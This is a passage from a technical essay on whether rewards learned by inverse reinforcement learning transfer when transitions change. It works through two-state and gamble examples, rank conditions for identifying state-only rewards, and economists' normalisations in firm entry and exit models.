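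The derivation uses the ordinary Bellman equation for the expert and the smoothed one for the learner, and the extra term is the difference between them. If the expert is also soft-optimal with the same α, the term appears in both equations and cancels. Zhang and Zhou used a trained SAC agent as the expert in their ant experiments, so the theorem's assumption about the expert doesn't hold there.

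AIRL's training signal already includes the entropy bonus −log π(a|s), even when the policy is trained with PPO. SAC adds a second bonus. When the policy matches the expert, AIRL's signal is zero everywhere, but SAC's bonus still pushes the policy to become more random. Training therefore can't converge to the expert's policy, which might distort the reward. Removing the log π term when using SAC would test whether counting entropy twice causes the distortion.

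The two optimisers also differ in other ways. In the first version of the experiments, Zhang and Zhou trained the ant's reward for 3 million steps with SAC and 10 million with PPO, on the grounds that SAC needed fewer steps to imitate well. SAC also reuses old experience, which changes the samples the discriminator has to tell apart from the expert's. An optimiser that reuses experience but has no entropy bonus could separate these two effects. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, in the point-mass maze, but its imitation results varied too much between runs to settle the question.

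### Other altered ants

*oIRL* (2020) reports AIRL scores on two other ants, one with a single shortened leg and one with all legs doubled in length. AIRL scored 134.3 on the first, where the true reward gave 335.4, and −11.6 on the second, where the true reward gave 142.9. The first pair is similar to the scores of Fu and colleagues, but the oIRL experimenters reused the policy from training and never optimised the learned reward on the new body. A score of about 40% of the true-reward result is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a reward has transferred. Fu and colleagues have better evidence of transfer, because the reused policy scored −58.8 on their ant.

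More recent results give higher scores on disabled ants. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,2 disabled (Source)* lists scores from January 2025 for a training environment in which two legs are already disabled. Two companion pages, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,3 disabled (Target)* and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 0,2 disabled (Target)*, list scores for ants with other pairs of disabled legs. As a percentage of the expert's score on the same ant, they are:

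| Method | Legs 1 and 2 (training) | Legs 1 and 3 | Legs 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | 82 | 87 | 88 |
| AIRL-ME | 72 | 62 | 61 |
| f-IRL | 74 | 47 | 46 |

AIRL-ME, evidently a variant of AIRL, loses about 10 percentage points after the change. This is small compared with the collapse of the state-action reward in 2017, but the change is also smaller, because the training ant already had to walk on two good legs and each new ant keeps one of them.

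f-IRL loses 27 or 28 points, although Zhang and Zhou class it among the methods that learn a state-only reward. Leaving out the action evidently doesn't guarantee good transfer on these ants. The three methods differ in more than the inputs to their rewards, so the comparison can't show what caused the losses. A cleaner test would run one method with and without the action on all three ants, and also train a policy on the true reward with the same optimiser.

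## Two states with random transitions

In the ring of eight cells, leaving the action out of the reward kept the training environment's transitions out of it because every move was deterministic. When outcomes are random, a state-only reward can also contain an absorbed term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give a two-state example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use it to study learning from two experts, but one expert is enough to show the problem.

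The states are 0 and 1, there are two actions, and γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In training, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25, whatever the current state and action. The expert is soft-optimal with λ = 1. Its actions don't affect the next state, so it picks each one with probability 0.5.

Suppose an IRL algorithm returns the opposite reward, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The expert's policy is soft-optimal for that reward as well. The two rewards differ by 0 in state 0 and by −2 in state 1, and this difference is an absorbed term if some potential Φ satisfies

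0.9m − Φ(0) = 0 and 0.9m − Φ(1) = −2,

where m = 0.75Φ(0) + 0.25Φ(1) is the expected potential of the next state. Subtracting one equation from the other gives Φ(1) = Φ(0) + 2, so m = Φ(0) + 0.5. The first equation then gives Φ(0) = 4.5, and so Φ(1) = 6.5 and m = 5. The absorbed term is the same for both actions, which is why the learned reward still depends only on the state.

Without the entropy bonus, V* is 2.25 in state 0 and 3.25 in state 1, so this Φ is 2V*. The bonus adds the same constant to V* in both states, which is harmless. With absorption strength c, the learned reward in state 1 is 1 − c. The opposite reward is the case c = 2, and at c = 1 the learned reward is 0 in both states.

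AIRL would not return c = 2. As in the earlier random problems, h must be constant when any action can lead to any state, and g is then constant too because the expert chooses each action equally often. The state-only version of AIRL would therefore return a constant reward here, which is the case c = 1. The opposite reward, c = 2, is a worst case, and a reward with no information seems the more likely failure.

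### After the transitions change

In the new environment, action 0 in state 1 leads to state 0, and every other state-action pair leads to state 1. An agent with the true reward goes to state 1 and stays there, for a return of 10 from state 1 and 9 from state 0. An agent with the opposite reward takes action 0 in state 1, but both actions in state 0 lead back to state 1, so it alternates between the two states. Its true return from state 1 is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26, a loss of 4.74. From state 0 its true return is 4.74, a loss of 4.26.

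A constant reward also does badly. With it, a soft-optimal agent chooses at random in state 1 and loses 3.10 when starting in state 1 and 2.79 when starting in state 0. These losses again exclude the entropy bonus.

The learned reward does not take the action as input, but the residual δ still depends on the action. It is 0.45 for action 0 in state 1, which now leads to the state with the lower potential, and −1.35 for every other state-action pair.

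Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of about 4.81, with the entropy bonus included and both starting states equally likely. Their formal definition multiplies returns by 1 − γ, but on that scale no loss in this example could exceed about 1.7. The 4.81 must therefore be a difference in discounted return without that factor, like the losses above.

Even so, the printed transitions give a loss of only about 1.1, not the reported number. With rewards this small, a soft-optimal agent acts quite randomly, staying in state 1 with probability 0.66 under the true reward and 0.36 under the opposite one. The loss comes to 4.81 if state 0 is reachable only by taking action 0 in state 0, so that nothing leads out of state 1. The printed rule is probably a mistake. Without the entropy bonus, the average loss over the two starting states is 4.5 for both versions of the transitions. We therefore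 can't use it to tell which version the paper used, but it does confirm that the opposite reward transfers badly in both.

The size of a change in the transitions does not reliably predict the damage it does. If the probability of reaching state 0 drops from 0.75 to 0.25 for every state and action, the expected potential rises from 5 to 6. The residual is then −0.9 everywhere, so no decision changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that these two environments have very different transition matrices but allow exactly the same shaping terms.

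A much smaller change can produce a wrong choice if it makes the actions differ. Suppose action 0 in state 1 leads to state 0 with probability 0.80 and the rest stay at 0.75. Without an entropy bonus, the agent with the opposite reward immediately prefers the wrong action, though it loses only 0.14 by doing so from state 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a sufficient condition for a reward learned from a single expert to transfer, within some error, when the transitions change slightly.

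### The gap in AIRL's theorem

According to Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues, none of this should happen. The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the transitions satisfy the decomposability condition, which requires a chain of links between all states. It concludes that any state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior in training gives the right policy under all other transitions.

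In the two-state example, state 0 can lead to both 0 and 1, which links the two states, so the theorem's condition holds. But the true reward and its opposite are both state-only and both explain the expert's behavior, so the theorem's conclusion is false in this example.

The proof starts correctly. It shows that the difference between the learned and the true reward must have the form

γE_T[Φ(s′)|s,a] − Φ(s)

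for every action a. Since both rewards are state-only, this difference can't depend on a. Fu and colleagues then infer that all successors of s must have the same potential, and the chain of links carries this equality to every state.

The inference is valid in a deterministic environment, where each action has one successor, so equal expectations mean equal potentials. With random transitions, the equation constrains only the expected potential over successors. In the example, the successors have potentials 4.5 and 6.5, but the expected potential is 5 for both actions, so the equation holds.

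So Theorem 5.1 needs deterministic transitions, which Fu and colleagues assume for their separate theorem about what AIRL recovers. The maze and the simulated robots in their experiments aren't affected in this way if the same action in the same state always has the same result.

In the two-state environment, the actions do nothing, so the expert's choices reveal nothing about the reward. But the gap also appears when the actions matter. One example has three states, A, B and C. In every state, the safe action leads to B, and the gamble leads to A or C with equal probability. The true reward is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the gamble is worth 0.45 more than the safe action, so the expert takes it 61% of the time.

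If A, B and C have potentials of −1, 0 and 1, the expected potential of the next state is 0 for both actions, so the absorbed term is −Φ(s). Adding it to the true reward gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 elsewhere. This learned reward makes A the goal instead of C, but fits the expert's behaviour equally well because the gamble reaches both states equally often. If the transitions later change so that the safe action leads to C and the gamble to A, an agent with the learned reward chooses the gamble and goes to A instead of C.

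In AIRL, the shaping part h must have the same value in A and C because the gamble can lead to either. Solving for g would then give a reward of 0.5 in both states, up to a constant. After the change, an agent trained on this reward would have no preference between the two actions.

### What determines a state-only reward

The correct condition follows from the same equation. A potential can hide in a state-only reward exactly when, in every state, all actions lead to the same expected potential:

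Σ over s′ of [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,b)] Φ(s′) = 0 for every state s and every pair of actions a and b.

The brackets can be written as a matrix with one row for each state and pair of actions. Constant potentials always satisfy the equations, and they are the only solutions if the matrix has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant only in that case. In the two-state example, every row is zero, so the rank is 0 instead of the required 1. In the gamble, every row is a multiple of (−1/2, 1, −1/2), so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

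The condition makes sense because the expert's preference between two actions shows how much better one distribution over next states is than another. If none of the available comparisons separates A from C, watching the expert for longer won't separate them either. Cao and colleagues also give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering rewards that don't depend on the action, and present them as a generalisation of Fu and colleagues' result.

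Zhang and colleagues propose a different test. They consider the decomposability condition too restrictive and hard to verify, and replace it with a condition on the matrix P, which contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows the expert's policy. Their Theorem 1 states that a state-only reward recovered by AIRL transfers to all transitions if

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

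where I is the identity matrix and γ is close to 1. They describe the condition as both necessary and sufficient.

In the two-state example, both rows of P are (0.75, 0.25). The rows of P − I are (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75), which are multiples of each other, so P − I has rank 1 and the condition holds. Yet the opposite reward fits the expert and fails to transfer. Letting γ approach 1 doesn't fix this, because the potentials of the two states differ by 2 for every discount factor.

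The proof goes wrong in two places. It first averages the equation for the absorbed term over the expert's actions, which gives

(γP − I)Φ = b,

where b is the difference between the learned and the true reward. Averaging discards the comparison between actions, and that comparison is the only thing that constrains Φ. For any γ below 1, the averaged system has a solution for every b, so by itself it rules nothing out. The proof then studies the equation with b = 0 and finds that its solutions approach constants. But b = 0 means that the learned reward is already correct, which is what the proof set out to show.

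The rank of P − I is |S| − 1 exactly when the expert ends up moving around in the same set of states wherever it starts. Many environments have this property, and it doesn't show whether the actions lead to different places.

The condition is not necessary either. In the earlier three-state problem, a1 leads from S to G and a2 leads from S to B. We can add a third action that waits in S. The expert can't leave G or B after reaching it, so there are two separate places it can end up, and the rank of P − I is 1. But the expert compares all three states when choosing in S, and its choices there determine a state-only reward up to a constant.

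| Environment | Rank needed | Rank of action differences | Rank of P − I | Does the policy determine a state-only reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Safe action and gamble | 2 | 1 | 2 | no |
| S, G and B with waiting | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 16 random states, 4 actions | 15 | 15 | 15 | yes |

The last row describes a typical random problem from Fu and colleagues' experiments. Three independent comparisons in each of 16 states give a matrix with 48 rows, and if the rows contain unrelated random numbers, the matrix will almost certainly have the maximum rank of 15. The true reward was then, up to a constant, the only reward depending on state alone that fitted the expert, which helps to explain how AIRL could recover it.

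This explanation is incomplete. If every action can lead to every state, a discriminator with a state-only g can't reach 1/2 everywhere, because f then depends only on s and s′ and can't match the expert's different probabilities for different actions. The argument that AIRL recovers the advantage doesn't apply in that case, so something else in the training must explain the reported success.

Zhang and colleagues base their claim about large random problems on the rank of P − I. If each row of P is a random probability distribution, one singular value of P − I is 0 and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows, which they confirm in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states. They conclude that the AIRL framework doesn't cause poor transfer. The calculation doesn't support that conclusion, since P − I is the wrong matrix. Their claim that the policy determines the reward still holds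 for large problems where each action has its own random transitions, because the matrix of action differences will also have full rank.

The two tests agree in the common case where one action, waiting, always leaves the agent where it is. The expected potential after waiting is Φ(s), so the expected potential after any other action must also be Φ(s). A state with the highest potential can then lead only to states with the same potential. If the agent can reach every state from every other, all potentials are equal. Averaging the equations for expected potential over the expert's actions gives (P − I)Φ = 0, so the rank condition of Zhang and colleagues is sufficient in this case.

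Fu and colleagues suggest adding self-transitions to meet the decomposability condition. With random transitions, this works if waiting is a separate action. The expert would then wait more often in state 1 than in state 0, which would show which state it prefers. A chance of staying put isn't enough, since state 0 in the example already has a 75% chance of leading back to itself.

Even with full rank, the reward may be hard to recover in practice. If action 0 in state 0 of the two-state training environment leads back to state 0 with probability 0.80, and everything else stays at 0.75, the rank becomes 1 and the policy determines the reward. But the expert with the true reward takes action 0 on 48.9% of visits to state 0, and an expert with the opposite reward would take it on 51.1%. It takes roughly 7,500 visits to state 0 before either share is two standard errors from one half.

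### Rewards that depend on the next state

As in the earlier problems, the shaping would be harmless here if it used the actual next state, adding 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward for each move.

However, the demonstrations are also consistent with many other rewards of the form r(s,a,s′). One of these adds an extra +1 for reaching state 0 and −3 for reaching state 1. In training, this extra term averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 whatever the agent does, so it doesn't change any policy's expected return. If the transitions change so that the agent always reaches state 1, the term lowers the reward by 3 at every step.

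| | True reward | With shaping | With the extra payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from 0 to 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 1 |
| Move from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1.35 | −3 |
| Move from 1 to 0 | 1 | −1.45 | 2 |
| Move from 1 to 1 | 1 | 0.35 | −2 |
| Staying in state 1 after the change | 10 | 3.5 | −20 |
| Alternating, starting in state 1 | 5.26 | −1.24 | −3.68 |

The rewards in all three columns explain the expert's behavior perfectly. The last two rows give returns without the entropy bonus. With shaping, staying beats alternating by 4.74, as it does under the true reward. With the extra reward, the agent leaves state 1 and alternates, as it does under the opposite reward.

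The extra reward is an example of what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which changes rewards without changing their average over next states, or any Q-value. S′-redistribution can also change the reward of impossible transitions by any amount, since these don't enter the average. The average depends on T, so the +1 and −3 cancel only because the odds in training are three to one.

Suppose we choose any target number for each state and action. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that some redistribution of the true reward under the training transitions T has an average under the new transitions T′ equal to the target wherever T and T′ differ.

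Suppose the true reward in state 1 is 1, and someone wants the reward for staying there after the change to be −100. The move from 1 to 1 then gets −100. To keep the training average at 1, the move from 1 to 0 must get x with 0.75x − 0.25 × 100 = 1, so x is 34.67. In general, the rewards for the two moves must satisfy two equations, one for the average under T and one for the average under T′. These equations never contradict each other when the two probability distributions differ, so a solution always exists.

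Skalse and colleagues conclude that the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment if the transitions differ in enough places. This applies to any data that can be computed from a Q-function, including a soft-optimal expert's policy. Skalse and Abate's slippery grid is another example.

Both depend on letting the reward vary with s′. Removing s′ from the reward's inputs prevents this, but it also turns harmless shaping into an absorbed term. A designer who picks the reward's inputs is therefore choosing between these two ambiguities, unless another restriction rules out both.

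Theorem 4.2 also concerns which rewards exist, not which one an algorithm will return, and it puts no limit on their size. Suppose the probability of moving from state 1 to state 0 falls only from 0.75 to 0.74. To change the average reward in state 1 from 1 to −1, the redistribution must assign 51 to reaching state 0 and −149 to reaching state 1. If the learner is instead limited to rewards between −3 and 3, this change can shift the average by at most 0.06. A bound on the rewards thus protects against small changes in the transitions, but it still allows the extra rewards of +1 and −3, which lower the average by 3 when state 1 becomes certain.

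## A firm that may leave its market

Restricting the reward's values, instead of its inputs, can also single out one reward. Economists use such restrictions in dynamic discrete choice, their name for estimating rewards from behaviour. They observe which of a few options a person or firm picks in each period, such as staying in a market or leaving it, and look for payoffs that explain those choices. To get a unique set of payoffs, they usually fix the payoff of one action at zero in every state, which they call a normalisation.

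The dynamic discrete choice model is nearly the same as the one in IRL. Each action's payoff includes a random shock that the firm sees and the researcher doesn't. If the shocks follow the usual extreme value distribution, the firm's choice probabilities are those of a soft-optimal policy. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, also find that the firm's choices determine its payoffs only up to one free number per state.

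### What fixing a payoff at zero does

Let J be the action whose payoff the researcher fixes. The estimated payoffs must explain the observed choices, so they equal the true ones plus an absorbed term with some potential Φ. For J the total must be zero:

r(s,J) + γE_T[Φ(s′)|s,J] − Φ(s) = 0.

Moving Φ(s) to the other side gives

Φ(s) = r(s,J) + γE_T[Φ(s′)|s,J],

which is the Bellman equation for an agent that takes J in every period. Φ(s) is therefore the value of always taking J from state s onwards, under the training transitions and leaving out the shocks. If J really pays nothing everywhere, Φ is zero and the estimated payoffs are correct. Otherwise the payoff of every other action absorbs a value that depends on where actions used to lead.

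*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) works this out for farmers who choose between corn and soybeans. Fixing the soybean payoff at zero subtracts from the corn payoff a term that depends on the value of planting soybeans every year. The estimated corn payoff is then this year's margin of corn over soybeans, plus the discounted effect of planting corn on next year's soybean payoff. If soybeans earn 50 dollars more per acre after corn than after soybeans, the estimate exceeds the margin by γ × 50 dollars. Anyone who reads it as the profit from a corn harvest is therefore including some of the earnings from a later soybean harvest.

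Other restrictions don't avoid the problem. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that any set of restrictions that yields a unique answer is equivalent to assuming particular payoffs for one action in every state. The answer is correct if those payoffs are correct.

### The exit decision

Suppose an incumbent firm earns 2 in each period it stays in its market. It can instead leave and sell its equipment for a scrap value of 10. A firm outside the market earns nothing, and entering costs 30, with profits starting in the next period. We set γ to 0.9 and ignore the shocks when working out the best plan.

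Staying forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the incumbent stays. Entering is worth −30 + 0.9 × 20 = −12, so an outsider stays out.

A researcher who doesn't know the scrap value sets the payoff of inactivity to zero. The potential is then the value of always being inactive, which is 10 for an incumbent and 0 for an outsider. This is half of V* in both states, so in the terms of the earlier examples c is 1/2. The estimated payoffs are:

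| Choice | True payoff | Absorbed term | Estimated payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent stays | 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 1 |
| Incumbent leaves | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Outsider enters | −30 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | −21 |
| Outsider stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these payoffs, staying forever is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0, the same gap of 10 as before. Entering is still worth −12.

Suppose that an active firm now has a 0.5 probability of losing both its place in the market and its scrap value after each period, perhaps because a regulator has started to withdraw licences by lottery.

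| Plan for an incumbent | True value, before | Estimated, before | True value, after | Estimated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Stay one period, then leave | 11 | 1 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Stay as long as possible | 20 | 10 | 3.64 | 1.82 |

The firm should now leave and take the scrap value of 10. Waiting one period earns 2 plus a 50% chance of the scrap value, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 after discounting, for a total of 6.5. An agent using the estimated payoffs stays, because under them staying earns 1 per period and leaving earns nothing. Under the true payoffs, always staying is worth 2/(1 − 0.45) = 3.64, which is 6.36 less than leaving now.

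The residual δ measures the error. Being active used to lead to an expected potential of 10 and now leads to 5, so δ is 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5 for each period of activity and 0 for inactivity. Adding it to the true profit gives 6.5 per period, which makes staying worth 6.5/0.55 = 11.82. This is 1.82 more than the scrap value, the same difference as in the last column.

A firm with the true payoffs should leave once the probability p of losing its place exceeds 1/9. The estimated payoffs favour staying at every p because they omit the scrap value the firm could lose. The estimated payoff of staying includes only the cost of delaying the sale by one period, which is 1, on the assumption that the sale will still be possible.

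A restriction can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. If the researcher sets the payoff of leaving to s instead of zero, the estimated payoff of staying becomes 1 + 0.1s, and the agent leaves when 0.9ps exceeds 1. At p = 0.5, leaving is the right decision, and the agent makes it for any s above 2.22. If s is too high, the agent may leave when it should stay. With s = 20, it leaves once p exceeds 5.6%, although staying is better up to 11.1%.

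Changing the discount factor can also mislead the same agent, even if the transitions stay the same. Below γ = 0.8, staying forever is worth less than 10, so the firm should leave. But the estimated payoff of staying is still positive, so the agent stays.

### Which predictions survive

Economists call a prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual. The normalisation does not affect a counterfactual if every set of payoffs that fits the data gives the same prediction.

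For new transitions, the condition follows from the formula for Φ. Write r_J for the list of J's true payoffs in all states, T_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and I for the identity matrix. The potential is then Φ = (I − γT_J)⁻¹ r_J, and the normalisation subtracts (I − γT_a)Φ from the payoffs of action a. This equals A_a r_J, where

A_a = (I − γT_a)(I − γT_J)⁻¹.

To normalise the true payoffs under the new transitions, the researcher would have to subtract Ã_a r_J, where Ã_a is the same matrix computed from T′. The researcher doesn't know r_J, so the prediction is safe only if A_a = Ã_a for every action. In the exit example, the amounts subtracted from the payoff of activity are 1 for an incumbent and −9 for an outsider. Under the new transitions they should be 5.5 and −4.5, so both are off by the residual, 4.5.

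Kalouptsidi and colleagues give this condition as necessary and sufficient when only the transitions change. They credit the result to Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit*, and Norets and Tang (2014), *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*. The condition is restrictive, but some large changes meet it. If the actions don't affect the next state either before or after the change, both matrices are the identity. That was the case in the two-state problem when the odds changed equally for both actions.

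The three papers together cover most of the changes that economists simulate:

| Change | Do all payoffs that fit the data predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding known amounts to payoffs | yes |
| Multiplying all payoffs by one positive number | yes |
| Removing an action, with the other transitions unchanged | yes |
| Changing one action's payoffs by a percentage | no |
| Giving one group another group's payoffs for only some actions | no |
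| Changing the discount factor | only if A_a = Ã_a |
| Changing the transitions | only if A_a = Ã_a |

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki proved that known additions are safe and that changes in transitions generally aren't, as did Norets and Tang, who also covered multiplication by a single number. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added the results on removed actions, percentages and groups. They also proved that the only changes to payoffs alone that are safe whatever the transitions are known additions, a common rescaling and a common constant.

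Adding a known amount to a payoff is safe when the transitions don't change. If a subsidy pays an entrant 5, the true and estimated payoffs both rise by 5, so they still differ by an absorbed term that cancels under those transitions. A percentage change can mislead because it also scales the absorbed term in the estimated payoff. Cutting the entry cost in the exit example by 10% should save the firm 3, but the estimated cost of 21 gives a saving of 2.1.

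Estimated payoffs can predict a firm's behaviour correctly but still get the change in its value wrong. If every payoff in the exit example doubles, the incumbent stays as before and its value rises by 20, from 20 to 40. With the estimated payoffs, its value rises by only 10, from 10 to 20. Kalouptsidi and colleagues therefore give a stricter condition for predictions about welfare. Adding known amounts to the payoffs meets this condition, but a general rescaling does not.

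*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) makes the point for a wider range of economic models. If a prediction changes with the normalisation, any apparently unique answer is "normalization-relative rather than model-driven". The paper describes predictions about observable quantities, such as choice probabilities, as the safest because they don't depend on the normalisation. In dynamic problems, however, even predicted choice probabilities can depend on it. The firm's probability of leaving is observable under the old transitions, but its predicted probability of leaving under new transitions can depend entirely on the assumed scrap value.

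### Two normalisations of one market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the difference in a simulated market with high, medium and low demand. The discount factor is 0.95, the scrap value is 10, entering costs 9, and an incumbent pays a fixed cost of 5.5 per period. They compute the firm's true choice probabilities and then estimate the payoffs twice, once with the scrap value set to zero and once with the fixed cost set to zero.

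The two restrictions put different potentials into the payoffs. Setting the scrap value to zero gives an incumbent a potential of 10, as in the exit example. Setting the fixed cost to zero gives it a potential of −110, which is minus the cost of paying 5.5 forever. An outsider's potential is zero in both cases.

| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
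| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Incumbent's profit, high demand | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chance of entry, low demand | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Same, with an entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Same, with the entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Same, with new transitions for demand | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The true entry cost is 9, so cutting it by 10% is the same policy as a subsidy of 0.9. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so a 10% cut makes entry slightly less attractive. With the fixed cost set to zero, the estimated entry cost is so high that a 10% cut is worth 11.35 instead of 0.9, and the firm enters almost every time.

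In the last row, δ is zero even though the transitions for demand change, because the scrap value and the fixed cost are the same at every level of demand. The potential therefore depends only on whether the firm is an incumbent, and the new transitions leave the expected potential unchanged. The rule about transitions is stricter because it allows any unknown payoffs for J. The exit example changes the firm's own chance of remaining an incumbent, and for that kind of change Kalouptsidi and colleagues still require a condition like A_a = Ã_a. They note that most published simulations of new transitions concern market conditions such as demand, and that these are safe if the assumed form of the payoffs is correct.

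### When land prices change

The assumed form fails if the scrap value depends on market conditions. The 2013 working paper by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, which has the same title as their article, gives an example in which firms must own land. The price of land affects the entry cost, the fixed cost and the scrap value. The data determine only two combinations of the three: the entry cost minus the scrap value, and the fixed cost plus the entry cost minus next period's expected discounted scrap value. The most common way to separate the three is to set the scrap value to zero.

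In their simulation, this makes the fixed cost look much more sensitive to land prices than it is. The true fixed cost rises by 0.03 when the land price rises by 1, but the estimated cost rises by 0.17. The extra 0.14 reflects the change in the current scrap value minus the expected discounted change in the next period's, so it depends on how land prices used to change.

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki then lower the average land price from 10 to 9. At any given current price, firms should be less likely to be active, because outsiders have more reason to wait for cheaper land and incumbents have more reason to sell before prices fall. But with the normalised payoffs, the predicted chance of entry at a land price of 10 rises from 5.3% to 7.3%, and the chance that an incumbent stays rises from 95.7% to 96.9%.

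The prediction has the wrong sign because of the residual. Under the new process, next period's expected land price is 0.1 lower at every current price. The scrap value rises by 0.96 per unit of land price, so with γ = 0.95 the residual is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09 in each period the firm is active. An agent with the estimated payoffs acts as if it received this amount as a bonus for each period in the market, for a discounted total of about 1.8 if it stays indefinitely.

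Averaged over all land prices, entry becomes more common because low prices now occur more often. The true probability of entry rises from 7.1% to 10.4%, but the normalised payoffs give 15.1%.

Competition between firms doesn't remove the ambiguity. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki find that data on several competitors provide extra tests of the model but still don't separate the three costs. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan's *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) lists the biases from normalisation among the issues that dynamic games share with other models of forward-looking agents.

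### Finding the missing payoff

More information about the payoffs can replace the normalisation. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest using a variable, such as the quality of local schools, that helps to predict land prices but doesn't affect the fixed cost and enters at most one of the other two costs. Firms facing the same land price but different schools expect different future prices, and their choices reveal how much they care about those prices. If the variable shifts the transition probabilities in enough independent ways, the scrap value is determined up to a constant. This requirement resembles the rank condition for state-only rewards, which also requires enough comparisons between distributions over next states.

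They also propose bounds based on weak assumptions, for example that costs and scrap values can't be negative. In the exit example, that assumption would allow any scrap value from zero upwards. It wouldn't show whether the value exceeds 2.22, which determines the decision at p = 0.5.

Sale prices are more informative if they reflect what an asset is worth to its owner. The theorem of Cao and colleagues allows only one reward for each value function, so knowing the values removes the ambiguity. Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply this idea to US farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had assumed that the payoff from not planting was zero apart from the part that depends on market returns. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead use land resale prices to estimate the remaining part, which they put at −2,380 dollars per acre in the year after a crop, with a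 95% confidence interval from −4,050 to −1,900. They reject the hypothesis that it is zero however long the land has been out of crops.

The two sets of estimates predict the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but they predict responses in different directions when the cost of replanting rises, as it might under a fertiliser tax. This is good evidence that the choice of normalisation matters outside simulations, though it relies on resale prices matching the values in the model. Kalouptsidi and colleagues assume a land market with many similar buyers, in which competition drives prices up to those values.

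### An anchor for medical treatment

For reward transfer, Hao and colleagues normalise rewards by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference or "anchor" policy. The economists' normalisation is a special case. If the anchor policy always takes action J, fixing the average means setting r(s,J), but the value can differ between states and need not be zero.

They tested the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment with four clinical variables and three treatments that a doctor can give or withhold, which makes 128 states and 8 actions. The anchor action is giving no treatment. The source environment, which supplies the expert's data, uses the simulator's original transitions. In the target environment, they changed how the clinical variables develop, the discount factor and the entropy weight.

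The experiment compares two ways of estimating the same anchored reward. The modular method estimates the reward from the expert's data, then holds it fixed while solving the target problem, so any error in the first fit carries over into the target reward. The coupled method solves the source and target problems together. If the source value function doesn't quite satisfy its Bellman equation, the remaining error shows how far the function is from the correct one, and the coupled equations use that error to correct the target reward. Small fitting errors in the source therefore cancel to first order, but the correction doesn't remove errors in the estimated source transitions.

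With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the results at two entropy weights were:

| Measure in the target environment | Modular, weight 0.05 | Coupled, weight 0.05 | Modular, weight 0.2 | Coupled, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of action values | 5.41 | 3.17 | 4.06 | 1.02 |
| Squared error of state values | 83.4 | 6.7 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |

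The coupled method estimates values much more accurately, but regret, the shortfall in the policy's performance, falls by only 2% and 4%. Reward accuracy and performance are only loosely linked here. At the lower weight, a variant that learns a correction to the modular solution had a squared reward error of 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the coupled method, but both had a regret of 0.168.

The guarantees cover the true reward only if it satisfies the anchor. Hao and colleagues use the symbol r* first for the reward that the two environments share, and then for the version that the anchor selects. Their bounds on value errors and regret use the anchored version. The two are the same if the stipulated reward for giving no treatment is correct in every state. If the true reward also depends on how ill the patient is, but the anchor assigns the same number to every untreated patient, the rewards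 for treatment would absorb part of that dependence, along with the source environment's predictions of how untreated patients develop.

In the exit example, if the payoff of inactivity were anchored at zero, both methods would approach payoffs of 1, 0 and −21 as the data grew. At a low entropy weight, regret measured with those payoffs would approach zero even though the firm would stay in the market and lose 6.36. If the anchor were instead set to 10 for an incumbent and 0 for an outsider, for example from records of equipment sales, the same methods would recover the true payoffs and the firm would leave.

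## Gridworlds with wind and a second set of demonstrations

Records of equipment sales could reveal the scrap value because they provide information about the payoffs. A learner can sometimes do without such information if it sees the expert pursue the same reward under two different transition functions.

Suppose the expert is soft-optimal under both T and T′. A learned reward that explains the first policy differs from the true reward by an absorbed term under T, with some potential Φ. If it also explains the second policy, the same difference must be an absorbed term under T′, with a potential Φ′ that may differ from Φ:

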